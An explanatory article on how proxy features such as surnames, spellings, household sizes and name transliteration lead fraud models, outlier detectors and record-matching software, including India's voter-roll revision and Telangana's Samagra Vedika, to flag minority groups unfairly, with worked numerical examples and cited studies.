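# Proxy features that encode cultural practice: how names, spellings and family customs lead algorithms to flag people unfairly

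## What is a proxy feature, and how can a custom be one?

A proxy feature is a piece of information about a person that stands in for a trait on which the law restricts unequal treatment, such as ethnicity, religion, sex or age. A surname is the standard example, because it often gives a fair idea of ethnicity. A benefit office that may not consider ethnicity can still record surnames. Computer systems now help decide whose benefit claim, loan application or voter registration gets extra scrutiny. Their designers commonly leave out the restricted traits, but the results can still differ sharply between groups. This is partly because names, spellings, household arrangements and dialects are customs that communities share, so recording a custom also records, to some degree, who belongs to the community.

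### A benefit office with 10,000 households

Imagine a town that pays housing benefit to 10,000 households and has staff to check 800 of them a year. To choose the 800, the office trains a model on its old case files. The model takes in features, which are pieces of information about a household, such as the surname, the number of people at the address and the distance to the parents' home. It learns to predict a label, the recorded outcome of past cases, which here is "fraud found". When a household's score is high enough, the system flags it for a check. In other systems, a flag can mean a hearing or a refusal. Ethnicity is a protected characteristic, a trait on which the law restricts unequal treatment, and the office has kept it out of the files.

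The label a model is trained on is only a record of an outcome, and the record can be wrong. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (Tschantz, 2022) gives the example of a parole board that wants to predict which prisoners will reoffend. The board has no reliable data on who reoffended, because some reoffenders escape arrest and some convictions are false, so it trains its model on reconviction within five years. A "fraud found" label has the same weakness, because it depends on where inspectors looked.

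Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 of the 10,000 households belong to an ethnic minority and 500 of the claims are faulty. A base rate is a share of the whole population, here 10% for the minority and 5% for faulty claims. If faulty claims are equally common in both groups, there are 50 in the minority and 450 in the majority. The office checks the 800 flagged households and finds 300 faulty claims. The other 500 households had done nothing wrong. The false positive rate is the share of households with nothing wrong that are flagged anyway, here 500 out of 9,500, or about 5%.

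If 190 of the 500 belong to the minority, then inspectors needlessly inspected 20% of its blameless households (190 of 950), compared with under 4% of the majority's (310 of 8,550), even though nobody entered ethnicity anywhere.

### Why deleting the characteristic does not remove it

Researchers call this problem redundant encoding. The data indicates group membership in more than one way, so deleting the column that names the group does not remove the information. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) takes the term from Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst and applies it to a bank that trains a model on twenty years of loan data with no record of skin colour. Some of the data will still correlate with skin colour, and the bank cannot simply discard all of it because some is relevant to repayment. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, lists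 ZIP codes, surnames and occupations among the features that can carry the same information as the deleted trait.

Deleting a column from a data set may do little to remove the information it holds. Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024), in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, examined the Adult data, a public data set describing 48,842 people from the 1994 US census that researchers commonly use to train models that predict income. One column gives each person's relationship to the householder. Virtually everyone listed as "Husband" is male and virtually everyone listed as "Wife" is female, so an analyst who deleted the column for sex could still infer the sex of almost every husband and wife. Yet relationship and sex score only 0.271 on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (interchangeable), because the other relationship values reveal much less about sex. The overall score therefore hides how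 much "Husband" and "Wife" reveal, and Sharma's point is that one such value is enough for a sufficiently flexible model to treat a subgroup differently.

The relationship column is a simple proxy, a single feature that reveals group membership. A complex proxy is a set of features that reveals it only in combination. Weerts and colleagues illustrate this with a school that once admitted only boys and later became mixed. Attendance alone is a weak sign of a person's sex, because the school now has many female graduates, and so is age alone. But everyone who attended the school and is above a certain age is a man. Tschantz gives an example closer to culture, in which the language someone speaks at home is a much better sign of being an immigrant once one also knows the country. Speaking Danish at home is unremarkable in Denmark but quite informative in Brazil. Features such as a browsing history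 are an extreme case, since no single page visit need reveal anything. *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) contrasts them with a name on a résumé, which is revealing by itself.

Complex proxies make it hard to solve the problem by banning particular traits. The law professor Hellman (2025), in *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard*, observes that if the law forbade a lender to use ZIP codes, the algorithm would use other correlated traits, perhaps slightly less accurate ones, and if the law forbade those too, it would use still others. This can happen without any ill will, because the training procedure searches for whatever predicts the label, and traces of a protected characteristic help when the label is related to it.

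A feature's proxy capacity is how well one can reconstruct a protected characteristic from it. A feature can have a high proxy capacity even if a system doesn't use it. For example, a photograph of a face has a high capacity for skin colour, but a system that sorts photographs may not use that information. Almost every feature correlates a little with ethnicity, and lawyers, philosophers and computer scientists disagree about which ones should count as proxies.

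### First names and age

The American lender Upstart uses first names to explain proxy features to its customers. Its *Detecting and eliminating proxies in underwriting models* describes a hypothetical loan model that is trained on repayment records and receives each applicant's name. James and Mary were the most common baby names of the 1950s, and Michael and Jessica of the 1990s. If the Jameses and Marys in the records repay less often, the model will give applicants with those names lower scores. A name doesn't affect anyone's ability to repay, but age may, and Upstart suggests falling income at retirement as the reason. Among people of the same age, the link between name and repayment disappears, so the model is using names as a proxy for age.

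The example is invented, and official birth counts support only part of it. The table combines figures from the Social Security Administration's *Top names of the 1950s* and *Top names of the 1990s*. Total births were almost the same in the two decades, so the counts are directly comparable.

| Name | Births in the 1950s | Births in the 1990s | Decade in which the name was more common |
|---|---|---|---|
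| James | 843,768 | 244,980 | 1950s, by 3.4 times |
| Mary | 625,606 | 75,723 | 1950s, by 8.3 times |
| Michael | 837,471 | 462,466 | 1950s, by 1.8 times |
| Jessica | at most 15,929 | 303,136 | 1990s, by at least 19 times |

(Jessica does not appear among the 200 most common girls' names of the 1950s, and the last name on that list had 15,929 births.)

Michael was the most common boys' name of the 1990s, but it is a poor sign that someone is young. It was also the second most common boys' name of the 1950s, when far more parents chose the same few names, so a Michael born in one of these two decades is more likely to have been born in the 1950s. Deaths since then will have narrowed the gap among living applicants. Mary and Jessica are better proxies for age. A name's strength as a proxy depends on the ratio of its frequency in one group to its frequency in the other, which statisticians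 call a Bayes factor, rather than on its rank in either group.

### When a feature records a custom

Choosing a baby's name by the fashion of the day is a custom that a generation shares. Other customs belong to a religion, a language or a region, and many of them shape personal names. The web standards body W3C has collected examples in a guide for people who design forms and databases. The Icelandic singer Björk Guðmundsdóttir has a patronymic, a name formed from her father's given name, where many databases have a field for a family name. Her father is Guðmundur Gunnarsson, so the two share no surname. A Malay woman called Zaiton who marries a man called Isa may stay Zaiton or become Zaiton Isa. In one Hispanic family in the guide, a Pérez Quiñones married a Padilla Falto, who became Padilla de Pérez, and their children are called Pérez Padilla, so only the children have the same family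 names as one another. Many people in southern India, Malaysia and Indonesia have only a single given name.

Transliteration, the rewriting of a name in another script, can make different names identical. For example, four different Japanese surnames all become Shōji in Latin letters. Some names explicitly include a person's group, such as an Indian name cited by W3C that is made up of a town, a given name and a caste.

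In some communities, it is customary for grown children to live with their parents or a few doors away, for couples to have many children, and for three generations to share an address. People's spoken dialects also show up in their writing. People follow these practices for reasons unrelated to benefit fraud or voter eligibility, which is why it matters when a system treats them as evidence.

None of these customs identifies members of a group perfectly. Wives normally keep their own names in China, and increasingly do so in the West. How well a custom works as a proxy also depends on the place. A patronymic is almost useless for inferring ethnicity in Reykjavik but quite useful in Madrid. Tschantz imagines a correlation that is absent in the world as a whole, strong in the United States, absent in the state of Georgia and strong in its capital, Atlanta. Whether the feature counts as a proxy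 then depends on the population examined.

### Three routes from a custom to a flag

The most familiar way for a custom to become a proxy is through a learned correlation. Suppose that inspectors in the imaginary town spent years concentrating on the district where most of the minority lives. They found more fraud there because they looked harder, so the label "fraud found" is now attached to minority households more often than their conduct warrants. This is label bias, an error in the recorded outcomes that differs between groups. A model trained on those records will give weight to the minority's surnames. Unbiased labels can produce the same effect if the outcome differs between the groups, for instance because one is poorer. In both cases, the custom affects the prediction only because it indicates group membership, and the model needs recorded outcomes to learn from.

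Software can also mishandle a custom without having learned anything from data. For example, a programmer might assume that everyone has a family name and make the field compulsory. W3C reports that people with only one name type "." or "Mr." to get past such forms. Any program that later compares such a record with an older one will find that the person's surname has changed. This can affect southern Indians and Malays who have no family name, even though the programmer held no view about either group.

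Such checks can affect millions of people, as in India's current revision of its electoral rolls. The Election Commission's software, ERONET, tries to match each voter's form to an entry in an older roll. Hindustan Times' *SIR* (2026) reports that 17.6 million voters were flagged for "logical discrepancies". Three weeks earlier, the newspaper had reported 1,933,134 flagged forms in Delhi alone, for reasons that included unusual age gaps and multiple births. Officials there stressed that a flag does not imply an error. How ERONET compares two names is undisclosed. The discrepancy categories look like hand-written rules. Fathima and Singaravel, in *Explained*, count up to 11 that could apply in Karnataka and found that officials in different states listed different triggers. India's Supreme Court has let the category stand in West Bengal as an interim arrangement without ruling on its legality.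 According to Jain (2026), in *'Logical Discrepancy' Category Allowed In Bengal SIR As Interim Arrangement*, the court asked how someone already on the 2003 roll could fall into it.

The last way a custom can become a proxy is by being rare. Some systems look for households that differ from the rest, on the theory that odd cases are suspicious. If, in the same town, seven or more people live together in 1% of majority households and 15% of minority households, that makes 90 majority and 150 minority households, or 2.4% of the town. An office that checks the rarest household sizes will visit all 240, and the minority, a tenth of the population, will receive 150 of the visits. The minority's families look abnormal largely because there are few of them. If the two groups were equal in size and had the same customs as now, 8% of households would be that large, and a family of seven would hardly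 stand out.

Computer scientists have made this criticism of outlier detection, which searches data for unusual cases. *FairOD* (2020) argues that these methods are used to flag statistical minorities in the hope that unusual cases are risky, and therefore also flag social minorities, whose numbers are small by definition. The methods usually work without labels, as *Fair Outlier Detection* (2020) points out, so "normal" tends to mean whatever the majority does. *Foundations for Unfairness in Anomaly Detection* (2024) describes a detector, trained on photographs of faces, that scored many African Americans as outliers in a collection where they made up under 15% of the images. The paper conjectures that the network used its limited capacity for more common features. It also reports that groups with many outliers wore different styles of hat.

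Danish benefit checks appear to work the same way. Amnesty International's *Coded Injustice* (2024) describes fraud models at Udbetaling Danmark, the country's benefits authority, that use household size, household composition and signs of cohabitation to find "statistical outliers". One model, called Really Single, predicts whether a claimant has a partner. Amnesty says it considers "unusual" or "atypical" living patterns, which are not clearly defined. A home with three generations, which is common among migrants, could count as atypical. The authority has not disclosed exactly how the model works. It released redacted documents on a few of its models but refused to provide the data needed to test for bias, so Amnesty identified a risk of discrimination but did not measure a difference in who gets flagged. Danish authorities disputed specific findings.

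Only the learned correlation requires learning from data. A programmer can simply make a surname field compulsory, and a clerk can count household sizes and set a cutoff at the rarest 2%. Many outlier detectors do learn what is normal from data, but they don't need records of who committed fraud, and correcting those records would not change their scores. One route can also lead to another. If an office stores each name mismatch as a "discrepancy" and later trains a fraud model on its files, a fault in the form becomes a feature in the model, which may then learn to treat people whose names never fitted the form as a risk.

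## Why do learning algorithms pick up such features?

A learning algorithm compares the model's predictions with the labels in old case files and adjusts the weight of each feature until the total error stops falling. Nobody decides how much a mismatched surname should count, as a programmer would when writing a fraud rule by hand. Any feature that lowers the error gets a weight, whatever the reason for its link with the label, because the calculation includes no information about causes.

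### A thousand claimants and one spelling

Suppose a benefit office trains a model on 1,000 past claimants, 800 from group A and 200 from group B (the numbers are invented). The files record an error in 5% of A's claims and 15% of B's. They also show whether a claimant's surname is spelled differently in two official registers, as can happen when two clerks transliterate the same name. The spelling varies for 10% of A and 60% of B. Within each group, claimants with and without the variation have the same error rate. The office has left group membership out of the data.

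| | Spelling varies | Spelling matches |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 80 people, 4 errors (5%) | 720 people, 36 errors (5%) |
| Group B | 120 people, 18 errors (15%) | 80 people, 12 errors (15%) |
| Both groups, as the model receives them | 200 people, 22 errors (11%) | 800 people, 48 errors (6%) |

A linear regression chooses the numbers that minimize the squared differences between predictions and labels. With a single yes-or-no feature, the best predictions are the averages in the bottom row, so the model starts everyone at 6% and adds 5 points if their spelling varies. Those 5 points, the feature's coefficient, come entirely from the mix of people in each column. Varying spellings are six times as common in B as in A (a Bayes factor of 6), so B makes up a fifth of all claimants but three-fifths of those whose spelling varies.

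If the office flags everyone with a predicted risk above 10%, it flags the 200 people with the variation. That is 60% of B and 10% of A. Only 22 of the 200 have a recorded error. The false positive rate is 60% in B (102 of 170) and 10% in A (76 of 760).

A decision tree, which sorts people by a series of yes-or-no questions, arrives at the same feature by another calculation. At each step it tries every available question and keeps the one that lowers the error most. Without any question, the best prediction is 7% for everyone, and the squared errors add up to 65.1. Asking about the spelling lowers the total to 64.7. Asking about the group would lower it to 63.5, and a further question about the spelling would then gain nothing. The spelling is worth asking about only because the group column is missing. The gain is small, and an analyst can tell the program to ignore small gains, but it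 still beats that of any feature unrelated to errors. (Many trees measure Gini impurity instead, which for yes-or-no labels ranks the questions in the same order.)

Putting the group column back doesn't always stop the model from using the proxy. Tschantz points to ridge regression, a common variant of linear regression that penalises large coefficients and so tends to spread weight over all the features that correlate with the label. In the example, ridge regression would give the spelling some weight even if the data included each claimant's group.

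### The omitted-variable formula

A feature can also be partly relevant. Suppose that a varying spelling itself adds 4 percentage points to the error rate in both groups, perhaps because letters go to the wrong person. People with the variation then have error rates of 9% in A and 19% in B, which average 15% across the 80 people in A and 120 in B. The rate for everyone else is still 6%. The model learns a gap of 9 points, but its output doesn't show that 4 come from the spelling and 5 from group membership.

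Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. Let *x* be the feature, *g* the omitted group membership (1 for B, 0 for A) and *y* the label, and suppose that

*y* = *a* + *bx* + *cg* + noise,

where the noise is unrelated to *x* and *g*. A regression of *y* on *x* alone gives a coefficient equal to the covariance of *x* and *y* divided by the variance of *x*. Substituting the equation for *y* turns this into

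learned coefficient = *b* + *c* × *d*,

where *d* is the coefficient from a regression of *g* on *x*. For a yes-or-no feature, *d* is the share of B among people who have the feature minus the share among those who don't. Here it is 120/200 − 80/800, or 0.5. With *b* = 4 points and *c* = 10 points, the formula gives 4 + 10 × 0.5 = 9. In the original example *b* was zero and the result was 5. If the model has other features too, the formula still holds, with *b* and *c* measured alongside those features and *d* taken from a regression of *g* on all of them.

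The product *cd* is zero if the feature is equally common in both groups (*d* = 0), or if the group's recorded outcomes are no different from everyone else's after accounting for the other features (*c* = 0). Economists have long known of the problem, and Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, propose a method for removing the *cd* part while keeping the feature.

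### Labels that depend on where inspectors looked

The 10-point difference between the groups is a difference in recorded errors. Suppose the true error rate was 15% in both groups, and inspectors found all of B's errors but only a third of A's. The files and the trained model would be the same. But of the 200 people the model flagged, 30 would have real errors, as many as the office could expect if it picked 200 people at random.

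*A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (2019) calls this kind of label bias "differential measurement error" and gives the example of arrests, which police may record differently in different places. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) cites research in Seattle which found that, among people delivering drugs, Black people were arrested at higher rates than white people because police were concentrated in certain areas.

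Their own simulation tested the common advice to give a model every feature available. In the simulated population, arrests depended on both behaviour and neighbourhood. They trained one model on past arrests alone and another on past arrests and neighbourhood. The model with neighbourhood data was always better at predicting future arrests, but it was worse at predicting future crime when neighbourhood had little effect on behaviour. If two people have the same arrest record and one lives in a more heavily policed area, that person has probably committed fewer offences, because it takes fewer to build up the same record there. The model with neighbourhood data still gives that person a higher risk score, since another arrest is more likely.

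Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove more generally that leaving a feature out of a linear model improves predictions of the true outcome if, among people who are alike on the other features, that feature rises with the recorded label but falls with the true outcome. If the label differs from the truth only by random noise, adding features still helps. An office usually can't tell which case it is in, because checking requires the true outcome, which the recorded label was used to replace.

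The problem can grow once the model is in use. In the earlier example of the office where both groups have a true error rate of 15%, suppose the office inspects the 200 flagged people thoroughly, finds all 30 errors, and treats everyone else as before. In the new files, the recorded error rate is 15% for people whose spelling varies and 6% for the rest, the same as in the variant where the spelling mattered. Even within group A, the recorded rate is now 15% with the variation and 5% without it, so an analyst who knew each person's group would conclude that the spelling predicts errors by itself. When the office retrains the model, the gap the model learns widens from 5 points to 9, although nobody's conduct has changed.

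Kristian Lum and William Isaac simulated a feedback loop in *To Predict and Serve?* (2016), using police records from Oakland and the published algorithm of PredPol, a predictive-policing company. The algorithm learns from recorded crime and receives no demographic data. It would have targeted Black residents for drug policing at about twice the rate of white residents, although both groups used drugs at roughly equal rates, and policing became more concentrated as the loop continued. A loop can also remove people from the data. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) gives the example of non-native speakers who stop using a product that serves them badly, and warns that a group may disappear from the pool of users. Eligible people might likewise stop claiming a benefit after repeated checks.

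### Few examples from minorities

Moritz Hardt's *How big data is unfair* (2014) argues that models would treat minorities worse even if every label were correct, because there is always less data about a minority and a custom can reverse a feature's meaning. Suppose a social network trains a model to recognise fake names. A unique name is a typical sign of a fake among white Americans, but it may be ordinary in a community where names are far more diverse. A simple model fitted to everyone will mostly learn the majority's pattern, and its overall accuracy can hide its errors on minority names. Hardt notes that a model with a 5% error rate overall could be wrong on 50% of ethnic names and none of the rest. These figures fit a population in which one name in ten belongs to the minority.

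Ceccon and colleagues compared the effect of scarce data with that of label bias and proxies. They trained models on seven data sets, two of them made up of medical images, to predict outcomes such as income or illness. They used one data set twice, for sex and for marital status. They deliberately damaged the training data, either by removing members of the disadvantaged group or by changing some of that group's favourable labels to unfavourable ones, and tested the models on undamaged data. They repeated each experiment ten times.

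The table shows their results for logistic regression and, on the images, neural networks. The gap is the difference between the groups in the share of people with a favourable label whom the model correctly identifies. The AUC column shows how well the other features together predict a person's group, from 0.5 (chance) to 1 (perfect).

| Data set and characteristic | AUC | Gap, undamaged data | Gap, group removed | Gap, 20% of labels changed | Gap, all labels changed |
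|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income), sex | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.55 |
| Adult (income), marital status | 0.99 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.63 |
| Crime (local violence), ethnicity | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| NIH (chest disease), sex | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.48 |
| Fitzpatrick17k (skin disease), skin type | 0.89 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| German (credit), age | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
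| Compas (reoffending), ethnicity | 0.69 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Folktables (employment), ethnicity | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

Removing the whole group from training significantly widened the gap in only two of the eight cases. Label bias did far more damage, especially when combined with strong proxies. In the four cases with an AUC above 0.9, changing all the labels produced gaps of 0.48 to 0.67. Where the proxies were weak, the models couldn't easily distinguish the people whose labels had been changed, so the false labels also lowered the advantaged group's scores. This kept the gap small but harmed both groups. Removing the strongest proxies one at a time from Adult and Folktables progressively reduced the effect of label bias on the gap.

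With a fifth of the labels changed, the gap was smaller in six of the eight cases when the training data left out the disadvantaged group entirely. This is weak evidence, because most of the differences were smaller than the variation between runs. But it can happen because fewer biased files give the model less opportunity to learn the proxy, as the example of the 1,000 claimants shows. If the office had only 20 files from group B instead of 200, the learned risks would be 6.3% with the spelling variation and 5.1% without it, and a 10% threshold would flag nobody.

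These results don't refute Hardt, who allows that extra data about the majority can help a minority if the same patterns hold for both. The two groups may well share patterns for income and chest disease, but they don't for the names in his example. The undamaged test sets were also random samples of the original data, so they kept any bias in the original labels.

### Shortcuts

Models can use a proxy because something is missing from their data, but neural networks sometimes rely on a convenient cue even when a better one is available. Researchers call this shortcut learning. A standard example is a network that learns to tell water birds from land birds using the background of the image. It does well when the birds are in their usual surroundings, but mistakes a duck on a lawn for a land bird.

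*Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) traces the term "shortcut learning" to a 2020 paper by Geirhos and colleagues. In 2019, McCoy and colleagues showed that the language model BERT relied on surface signs, such as shared words, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On that basis, "the lawyer praised the judge" wrongly seems to follow from "the lawyer was praised by the judge". In 2020, Shah and colleagues attributed such failures to simplicity bias, trained networks' tendency to learn the simplest rule that fits the data.

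*Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021) tested which cues networks prefer by training them on images in which several cues predicted the label equally well. The networks favoured colour over orientation, for example, and on photographs of faces they tended to favour ethnicity over age. The paper's explanation is that far more of a network's possible settings correspond to simple rules than to complicated ones, so training is more likely to end at a simple rule. Yang and Dziugaite (2023), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, add that early in training, a misleading cue with little noise can almost entirely determine a network's output on most examples.

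*Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports controlled experiments in which deeper networks had a stronger shortcut bias, while theory indicates that linear models have none. The regression on the 1,000 claimants can therefore pick up the spelling without this bias, simply because the group column is missing. A deep network trained on the same office's files might also rely on the spelling over a better predictor that is harder to extract, because a spelling mismatch is a single yes-or-no value, while evidence of what causes errors may be spread over a dozen payslips.

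The amount of data affects which cue a network prefers. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the training data, which consists of a rule and the corrections needed where the rule predicts badly. The length of the rule is fixed, but the corrections grow with every record. Suppose a better rule takes 1,000 more bits to state than a crude one but shortens the corrections by a tenth of a bit per record (invented figures). The crude rule then gives the shorter total description until there are more than 10,000 records.

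They tested this on images of handwritten digits, which networks had to sort into low and high numbers. The digit's shape was the real basis for the label. Its colour was an easy but unreliable cue, and small patterns at the edge of some images revealed which of several sources an image came from. With little data the networks relied on colour, and with more they switched to shape. In the experiments with edge patterns, they relied on shape at first but switched to the patterns as the data grew, because the patterns predicted the label better as long as the sources stayed the same. The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. The images were partly artificial and their cues could be separated cleanly, whereas features in a benefit file overlap. Still, the results are a reason to doubt that more data will cure shortcuts, because a large enough data set can lead an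 algorithm to learn complicated signs of where a record came from.

### Do better models find more proxies?

The law professors Prince and Schwarcz (2020) argue in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* that the problem will grow as models improve. They focus on traits that help predict what a firm wants to know but that the law forbids it to use, and whose predictive power no permitted data captures more directly. A model barred from using such a trait or its obvious proxies will use less obvious ones, as in Hellman's example of ZIP codes. Prince and Schwarcz give the example of the gene for Huntington's disease, which all but guarantees the illness. An insurer's model that is barred from using the genetic test could use family history or visits to a support group's website. They write that models become better at finding such proxies with more training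 data.

Suppose the 1,000 claimants also differ in a second custom which, like the spelling, is found in 10% of A and 60% of B, and which is unrelated to the spelling within each group. The model then predicts a risk of 14% for people with both customs, 9% for people with one and 5.5% for people with neither. A 10% threshold flags 80 people, 72 of whom belong to B. The spelling alone achieved a quarter of the reduction in error that the missing group column would have given, and the two customs together achieve 40%. More records also help the model find weak proxies. With 1,000 files, the 5-point gap in risk between people with and without the spelling has a standard error of about 2.4 points, so it is barely distinguishable from chance. With 100,000 files, the standard error is about 0.24 points, so the model could detect even a custom that shifts the prediction by one point.

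Prince and Schwarcz accept that the problem may decrease as data improves when a forbidden trait is useful only because it stands in for permitted information the model lacks. They compare this to omitted-variable bias. For example, an employer may need tall workers but have no record of height. Its model might then use applicants' viewing habits as a proxy for sex, and sex as a proxy for height. Once the employer records height, inferring sex no longer improves the model's predictions. Car insurance is an intermediate case. Sex helps predict claims partly because young women drive more carefully than young men, and insurers long had no good measure of care. Devices that record sudden braking now provide one, and a model with access to this data may stop using proxies for sex.

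In the formula, adding more customs helps a model reconstruct *g*, while adding the right causal variable reduces *c*. Suppose the claimants' errors come from irregular pay, which is hard to report correctly. In both groups, the error rate is 23% among people with irregular pay and 3% among everyone else, but 10% of A and 60% of B are paid irregularly. This gives the original overall error rates of 5% for A and 15% for B. If pay is unrelated to the spelling within each group, a model that includes pay gives the spelling no weight. It is also more accurate, since 46 of its 200 flags find an error, compared with 22 before. But it still flags 60% of B and 10% of A.

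Adding a better variable also requires good measurement. If the office's records catch only half of the irregular earners in each group, the remaining claimants have an error rate of 8.0% when the spelling varies and 4.6% when it matches, so the model still uses the spelling. For Huntington's disease, there is no better variable to add because the forbidden trait is itself the cause. Many traits fall between these two cases. Prince and Schwarcz note that women live longer than men partly because of biology, measurable habits such as smoking, and social factors that are hard to measure. Data on smoking would therefore remove only some of the reason to use a proxy for sex.

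Label bias is another problem that better data about claimants cannot fix. If inspectors recorded more errors in group B because they looked harder, no fact about the claimants' pay or conduct will explain the difference, because the variable missing from the model is how closely the office inspected each claimant.

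## How do naming customs cause false matches and mismatches in official records?

Official databases often lack a shared identity number, so governments use software to decide whether entries in two lists refer to the same person. This is called record matching or entity resolution. Some matching programs learn from example pairs and others follow hand-written rules. Matching relies heavily on names, and how people write their names depends on language, religion and marriage. The software can produce a false match, treating two people as one, so that a poor man appears to own a stranger's car. It can also produce a mismatch, treating one person as two, so that somebody who has voted for decades appears to be missing from an old electoral roll.

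### From two names to a match

Matching usually starts with normalisation, in which the program puts every name in a standard form, for instance by converting it to lower case, removing punctuation and spelling out common abbreviations. The Star's *India voter register deletions spark outrage over AI use and poll fairness* (2026) reports that officials struck Faridul Islam, of Kolkata, off the electoral roll because it listed him as "Fa. Ridul". Removing the full stop, the space and the capitals makes "Fa. Ridul" and "Faridul" identical.

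The program then chooses which records to compare. A matching system in the Indian state of Telangana draws on more than 380 million records, according to Amnesty International, and comparing each with every other would take about 72 quadrillion comparisons. Programs therefore sort records into blocks, such as people in one district whose surnames begin with the same letter, and compare only within a block. They can miss a true match if one person's records fall into different blocks. Many Oraon, members of a tribal community in eastern India, spell their surname Xalxo, but software that converts the Bengali spelling into English letters produces Khalkho. If the blocks depend on the first letter, the program never compares a person's record under Xalxo with their record under Khalkho.

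For each remaining pair, the program calculates a similarity score. A common basis is the edit distance, the smallest number of single-letter insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one name into the other. Let *D*(*i*, *j*) be the distance between the first *i* letters of one name and the first *j* letters of the other. The program fills in a grid of these values, starting from *D*(*i*, 0) = *i* and *D*(0, *j*) = *j*, with the rule

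*D*(*i*, *j*) = the smallest of *D*(*i*−1, *j*) + 1, *D*(*i*, *j*−1) + 1 and *D*(*i*−1, *j*−1) + *s*,

where *s* is 0 if the *i*-th and *j*-th letters agree and 1 if they differ. The last value in the grid is the edit distance between the full names. Dividing it by the length of the longer name and subtracting the result from 1 gives a similarity between 0 and 1.

Mizanur and Mijanur differ in one of seven letters, so their similarity is 1 − 1/7, or 0.86. Bengali usually writes *z* and *j* with the same letter, so either English spelling is reasonable. Bandopadhyay and Banerjee are two forms of one Bengali surname, but they share only their first three letters. Turning one into the other takes nine single-letter edits, and the longer form has twelve letters, so their similarity is 1 − 9/12, or 0.25.

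The table adds variants from reports on West Bengal's electoral roll by The Star, the news site The Wire and The Reporters' Collective, a group of investigative journalists (*ECI misled the SC on SIR in West Bengal*). The last two rows show pairs of different names for comparison.

| One form | Other form | Edits | Similarity | Same name? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mizanur | Mijanur | 1 | 0.86 | Yes |
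| Hossain | Hussain | 1 | 0.86 | Yes |
| Sabera | Chabera | 2 | 0.71 | Yes |
| Xalxo | Khalkho | 4 | 0.43 | Yes |
| Chattopadhyay | Chatterjee | 8 | 0.38 | Yes |
| Sheikh | Sk | 4 | 0.33 | Yes |
| Mohammed | Md | 6 | 0.25 | Yes |
| Bandopadhyay | Banerjee | 9 | 0.25 | Yes |
| Rahman | Rahmat | 1 | 0.83 | No |
| Kamal | Jamal | 1 | 0.80 | No |

Finally, the program treats every pair that scores above a threshold as a match. No threshold gets all ten pairs right, because the two pairs of different names score higher than six of the variants. A threshold of 0.85 correctly rejects the different names, Rahmat and Jamal, but also rejects variants such as Md and Banerjee. A threshold of 0.2 accepts all ten pairs. Most systems also compare dates of birth, addresses or fathers' names, which helps if those details are reliable.

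A change of name at marriage is harder still to match, because the new surname need not resemble the old one. *Documents at the Indian border*, by the anthropologist Ray, draws on fieldwork on the river islands of Murshidabad, a district of West Bengal, where women marry across the islands and change their names. If Rina Das becomes Rina Mondal, her old and new full names have a similarity score of 0.64. The Star quotes a union leader who found the titles Khatun, Begum and Bibi, which many Muslim women use as a last name, interchanged in the rolls. Khatun and Bibi have no letters in common, so their similarity score is zero.

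### A stranger's car in Telangana

Telangana uses a system called Samagra Vedika to decide who is eligible for food rations, pensions and other support. It links records of cars, land, electricity connections and benefits, and a family that appears to own a car can lose its entitlement. In January 2024, Al Jazeera reported that the system had attributed property to the wrong people. In one case, a widow lost her food rations because the software linked her husband to a car whose owner had a similar name.

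Amnesty International, which investigated the software, says it uses machine learning to score how likely two records are to belong to the same person. The exact design is undisclosed. The supplier, Posidex Technologies, treats the software as proprietary, and public agencies have cited this in refusing information requests. Presentations by the state government suggest that the system compares names, addresses, dates of birth, phone numbers and fathers' names. Programs of this kind are designed to allow for variation. One of Amnesty's examples is "N Radha Murali Krishna" and "N Radha Muralee Krishna", which a program that required identical spelling would treat as two people.

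This tolerance becomes dangerous when a program compares each claimant with a very long list. Suppose a matcher wrongly accepts one in a million pairs of unrelated people, and the state has a million registered car owners (both figures are invented). Comparing a claimant with every owner would then produce one false match per claimant, on average. Blocking reduces the number of comparisons, but it keeps the pairs that look alike, which are the ones most likely to be matched wrongly.

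The risk of a false match is also higher in communities that use fewer names. If a district has 1,000 car owners, a man whose name is shared by one in 20 men will have the same name as about 50 of them, while a man whose name is shared by one in 5,000 will probably match none. A well-designed program therefore gives little weight to a match on a common name. It is not known whether Samagra Vedika does this, and nobody has published a comparison of its errors by religion or caste.

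The choice of matching threshold depends on which error the operator wants to avoid. A looser match finds more supposed car owners and saves more money, but it links some people to cars they don't own. According to Amnesty, the state began its presentation to the World Bank with the money saved by stopping improper payments and mentioned false accusations much later. Al Jazeera found that offices refused to overturn the system's decision even when claimants produced evidence against it.

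Amnesty spent a year trying to test EntityMatch, the commercial product on which Samagra Vedika is based. Its researchers planned to run invented records through it and see which ones it linked, but they gave up because access cost too much. The evidence of harm therefore comes from individual cases, and the overall rate of false matches is unknown.

### The triggers in India's voter-roll revision

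Unlike the Telangana claimants, whose records the software linked too readily, voters in India's Special Intensive Revision suffered because software failed to link their records. This overhaul of the electoral rolls began in July 2025. The Election Commission asked voters to show that they or a relative had been on the rolls of 2002 to 2004, when it last carried out such a revision. Anyone who could would need no further documents. The Chief Election Commissioner presented this as relief for voters, since they could rely mostly on the database.

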